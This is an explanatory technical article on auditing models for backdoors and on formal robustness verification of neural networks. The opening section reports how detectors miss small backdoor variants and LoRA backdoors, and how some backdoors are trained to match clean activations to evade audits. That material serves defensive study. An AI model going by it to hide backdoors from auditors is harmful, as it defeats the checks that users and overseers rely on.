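Bulut's results show that a method can easily miss a small variation in a backdoor. The method was good at finding backdoors that replaced the end of a host's name, but it caught only six of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character. It also missed all 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which change a model by adding small matrices to it, although the comparison of outputs caught 41 of them. Bulut didn't test the method against attackers who know how it works and try to avoid detection.

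How reassuring a clean result should be depends on which alterations the method can detect. If one model in ten is altered, and all the alterations are of the kind that Zeng and colleagues tested, only about 1% of the models that pass their detector will be altered. But if half of the altered models were altered in some other way, and the detector flags these no more often than it flags clean models, about 5.7% of the models that pass will be altered, and the audit will have reduced the risk by less than half instead of by about nine-tenths.

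Some backdoors are also designed to evade detection. The tests in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* include backdoored models trained to have the same activations as clean models on poisoned examples, so an auditor looking for unusual activations would find none on those examples. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that also includes an evasive backdoor, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none could reliably reveal what the backdoor was.

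An audit is much more effective when the auditor can compare the model with a clean version. In earlier tests that Bulut reports, a language model identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but flagged only two of the 17 backdoored models when it saw each one alone. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the original that its supplier claims to have used. Ordinary finetuning changes many weights slightly, whereas the backdoor they studied changes a few neurons a lot.

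They also want users to know that a model can pass an audit and still be unsafe. They advise users to keep passwords and important systems out of an AI agent's reach unless it needs them, and to log the commands it runs. Cryptographic signatures can show who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since, but a supplier can also sign a backdoored model.

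## What is lost when robustness is verified neuron by neuron?

Unlike an audit, robustness verification aims for a proof: that no input within a set range changes the network's answer. For a photograph of a stop sign, the range might contain every image whose brightness values differ from the original by at most one step out of 255. If *f*_stop is the score for "stop sign" and *f*_other is the score for any other label, the verifier has to show that

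*f*_stop(*x*) − *f*_other(*x*) > 0

for every image *x* in the range. Trying them all is impossible. Even a tiny colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can stay the same, rise by a step or fall by a step, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ combinations. The proof also covers nothing outside the range, so it wouldn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger is a sticker, because a sticker changes some pixels far more than this.

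Exact verification is slow because the problem is NP-hard. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note that one exact verifier could take several hours on a network with only 300 neurons. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually "sound but incomplete", according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They compute bounds that always contain the true outputs but may be too wide, so they never certify an unsafe network but can fail to certify a safe one.

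### Two neurons that can't both reach their maximum

The usual way to get these limits is to bound each neuron separately. An example from Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, shows what this loses. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between −1 and 1 and feed two ReLU neurons:

*y*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*y*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

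Suppose the network is safe as long as *y*₁ + *y*₂ stays below 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the network is safe. When both neurons are active, their sum is 2*x*₁, which is at most 2. When only one is active, the sum is also at most 2.

The simplest verifier computes a range for each neuron's output. If two neurons each have an output between 0 and 2, the verifier can only prove that the sum of the outputs is at most 4.

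A better verifier relates each neuron's output to its pre-activation, *z*, which is the weighted sum before the ReLU. Here both pre-activations range from −2 to 2. The tightest linear bounds for a single neuron are *y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z* and *y* ≤ *z*/2 + 1, which form a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. Adding the two upper bounds gives

*y*₁ + *y*₂ ≤ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2 + 2 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The limit of 2.5 therefore holds, but these bounds can't prove it. At *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, for instance, each neuron outputs 1, but its upper bound is 1.5.

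The slack is easier to see if we write the ReLU as *y* = *z*/2 + |*z*|/2. The separate bounds replace |*z*| with its largest value, 2, for both neurons at once. But |*z*₁| + |*z*₂| equals twice the larger of |*x*₁| and |*x*₂|, so it never exceeds 2. Using this fact gives a joint bound:

*y*₁ + *y*₂ ≤ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

A search for correlated neurons would not reveal the problem. If the inputs are independent and uniformly spread, the correlation is exactly zero between the two pre-activations and only −0.125 between the two outputs. The pre-activations still depend on each other, since *z*₁ can equal 2 only if both inputs are 1, and then *z*₂ must be 0. Correlation depends on how often combinations of values occur, but a verifier has to cover every possible combination, however rare.

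### The limit of separate bounds

Salman and colleagues asked whether better bounds that treat each neuron separately would solve the problem. They showed that many existing verifiers approximate the same relaxation, which for ReLU networks is called the triangle relaxation. A relaxation replaces a neuron's exact behaviour with a larger but simpler set of possibilities. They then used over 22 CPU-years of computation to find the best results this relaxation could give for networks trained on small images.

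The best results were only slightly better than those of a faster method. For each image, the verifier proved that no change up to a certain size could alter the answer, and an attack searched for the smallest change that did. The change found by the attack was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the proven size. If the proof covered changes of up to 0.02, for example, the attack might first succeed somewhere between 0.03 and 0.10, and nobody would know whether changes between those two sizes could alter the answer. Salman and colleagues called this limit a barrier.

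*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this limit while still treating each neuron separately. It relates a neuron's output to its individual inputs, not just to their weighted sum. In the example, *x*₁ is at most 1, so *y*₁ ≤ 1 + *x*₂ and *y*₂ ≤ 1 − *x*₂. Adding these bounds cancels *x*₂ and gives an upper bound of exactly 2 on *y*₁ + *y*₂. Each bound describes only one neuron, but both include *x*₂, so together they preserve the neurons' dependence on the same input.

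The verifier can also split the problem into cases, a method known as branch and bound. If *z*₁ is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 2. If *z*₁ is positive, the first neuron outputs exactly *z*₁, but the triangle for the second still allows a total of 3, so the verifier has to split that case again by the sign of *z*₂. After that, every case has a maximum of 2.

| Method | Upper bound on *y*₁ + *y*₂ |
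|---|---|
| Separate ranges | 4 |
| Separate triangles | 3 |
| Separate triangles, split on the first neuron | 3 |
| Separate triangles, split on both neurons | 2 |
| Separate bounds in terms of the inputs | 2 |
| Joint bound | 2 |

Three cases are easy to check, but the number can double with every neuron whose sign is uncertain, so 30 such neurons could produce over a billion cases.

### Bounding neurons in groups

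Singh and colleagues' method, k-ReLU, finds joint bounds for groups of *k* neurons. It computes the possible outputs for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive neurons, then encloses all these outputs in the smallest convex shape. A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

For a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, the box containing all the possible outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ when neurons were bounded separately, 5.1 × 10⁷ when they were bounded in pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ in groups of three. These volumes overstate the gain because the box has ten dimensions, one for each digit. On average, pairs made the range of each output about 5 times narrower, and groups of three about 8 times narrower.

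The amount of computation rises steeply with *k*. A group of three neurons has 8 combinations, and k-ReLU describes its inputs with 3³ − 1 = 26 inequalities. A group of ten has 1,024 combinations and needs 59,048 inequalities. Finding the enclosing shape for each group can take exponential time. A layer of only 100 neurons also contains 161,700 groups of three to choose from.

In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) made this faster by approximating the enclosing shape. For a group of four ReLU neurons, the exact calculation takes several minutes and the approximation takes less than 50 milliseconds. They found it best to use the time saved for more groups instead of larger ones, so they used groups of three in all their experiments.

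The table gives the number of images, out of 1,000, for which each verifier proved that the answer couldn't change. OptC2V comes from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, and kPoly comes from Singh and colleagues. The last column is an upper limit on how many any verifier could prove.

| Network | OptC2V | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 429 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
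| Digits, 8 layers of 200 neurons | 528 | 506 | 624 | 911 |
| Digits, convolutional, trained to be verifiable | 771 | 736 | 775 | 804 |
| Small photographs, 107,496 neurons, trained to be verifiable | – | 245 | 249 | 290 |

On the first network, DeepPoly, a fast verifier that bounds each neuron separately, proved about 16% of the images robust, compared with 51% for PRIMA. Joint bounds don't account for the whole gap, because PRIMA also uses slower techniques to narrow each neuron's range. The comparison with kPoly is fairer, since the two have similar set-ups and differ mainly in how many groups of neurons they can bound jointly. PRIMA took about 160 seconds per image, roughly half as long as kPoly.

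Joint bounds helped much less on networks trained to be verifiable, where simpler methods already prove most of what is possible. This training also lowers accuracy. The photograph classifier in the last row classified only 290 of the 1,000 images correctly, even before any perturbation.

Splitting a verification problem into cases is a strong competitor to PRIMA. Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, which does this splitting on a graphics processor, using 100 images on each of two networks. PRIMA proved robustness for 57 images on the first network and 43 on the second, while β-CROWN proved it for 43 and 46. The two approaches can also be combined, since tighter bounds reduce the number of cases a verifier has to split.

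### What joint bounds still can't express

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that enlarging the groups of neurons does not always give the exact answer, even if a group contains every neuron in a layer. They have since checked all their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

The argument relies on convexity. Suppose that either of two neurons can output as much as 2 when the other is inactive, but that their outputs add up to at most 1 when both are active. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are then possible, but (1, 1) is not. Any convex shape that contains the first two pairs also contains (1, 1), because it lies halfway between them. If the later layers compute |*y*₁ − 1| + |*y*₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but a verifier that uses a convex shape can't prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output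 weights by 1,000 raises the error from 1 to 1,000, and larger weights can make it arbitrarily large.

Treating several layers together doesn't remove the problem. For any fixed fraction of the layers short of the whole network, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which the bounds are off by an arbitrarily large amount. The result also covers smooth nonlinearities such as the sigmoid, but it doesn't show that trained networks are usually like this.

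Joint bounds still have an advantage over separate triangles. Earlier work had shown that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, each between 0 and 1, can have exact bounds from separate triangles. For example, if we write the larger number as *x*₂ + max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), the triangle gives a maximum of 1.5 instead of 1. Mao and colleagues prove that any ReLU network has an equivalent version for which joint bounds are exact. However, they use the exact answer to build this version, so the proof doesn't provide a practical method.

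Their result about splitting is closer to practice. In the worst case, a verifier that uses the best joint bounds for each layer needs no more cases than one that uses separate bounds, and sometimes exponentially fewer. In the two-neuron example, the joint bound requires no splitting. But computing the best joint bounds for a whole layer takes a lot of computation, so a proof with fewer cases may not be faster.

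### How large a network can be verified?

An annual competition is a good guide to what verifiers can do now. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combined linear bounds with splitting on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also used cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

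The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. Even Llama 3.1 8B has about 58 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

Small networks can also be hard to verify. The competition included two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, roughly a two-thousandth as many as VGG-16, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties. This result isn't directly comparable with the one for VGG-16, because the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easy cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties. That result needs checking, because Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose unsound proofs, and ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results on other benchmarks.

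Transformers are harder to verify partly because they multiply numbers that depend on the same input, both in attention and in gated neurons. Suppose a network multiplies 1 + *x* by 1 − *x*, where *x* lies between −1 and 1. Each factor ranges from 0 to 2, so bounding them separately gives a maximum of 4, but the product is 1 − *x*², which is at most 1. Errors can also compound with depth. If each of 32 layers made the bounds 1.5 times too wide, as the triangles do in the example with two neurons, the final bounds would be about 430,000 times too wide.

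For a language model, it is also unclear which inputs the proof should cover. A photograph has a natural set of neighbours, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Covering every possible text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs whose structure the verifier can use, such as all texts that match a formal pattern.

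The competition's text benchmark avoids this difficulty by leaving the language model out of the proof. A language model first turns each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then draws a box around these lists and checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters on every point inside. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, but 662 of the answers were counterexamples, which need not correspond to any real sentence. A proof also doesn't cover new paraphrases that the language model places outside the box.

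Verification has begun to cover parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2. That model has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16, but the bounds apply to what individual attention heads do, not to which word the model predicts.
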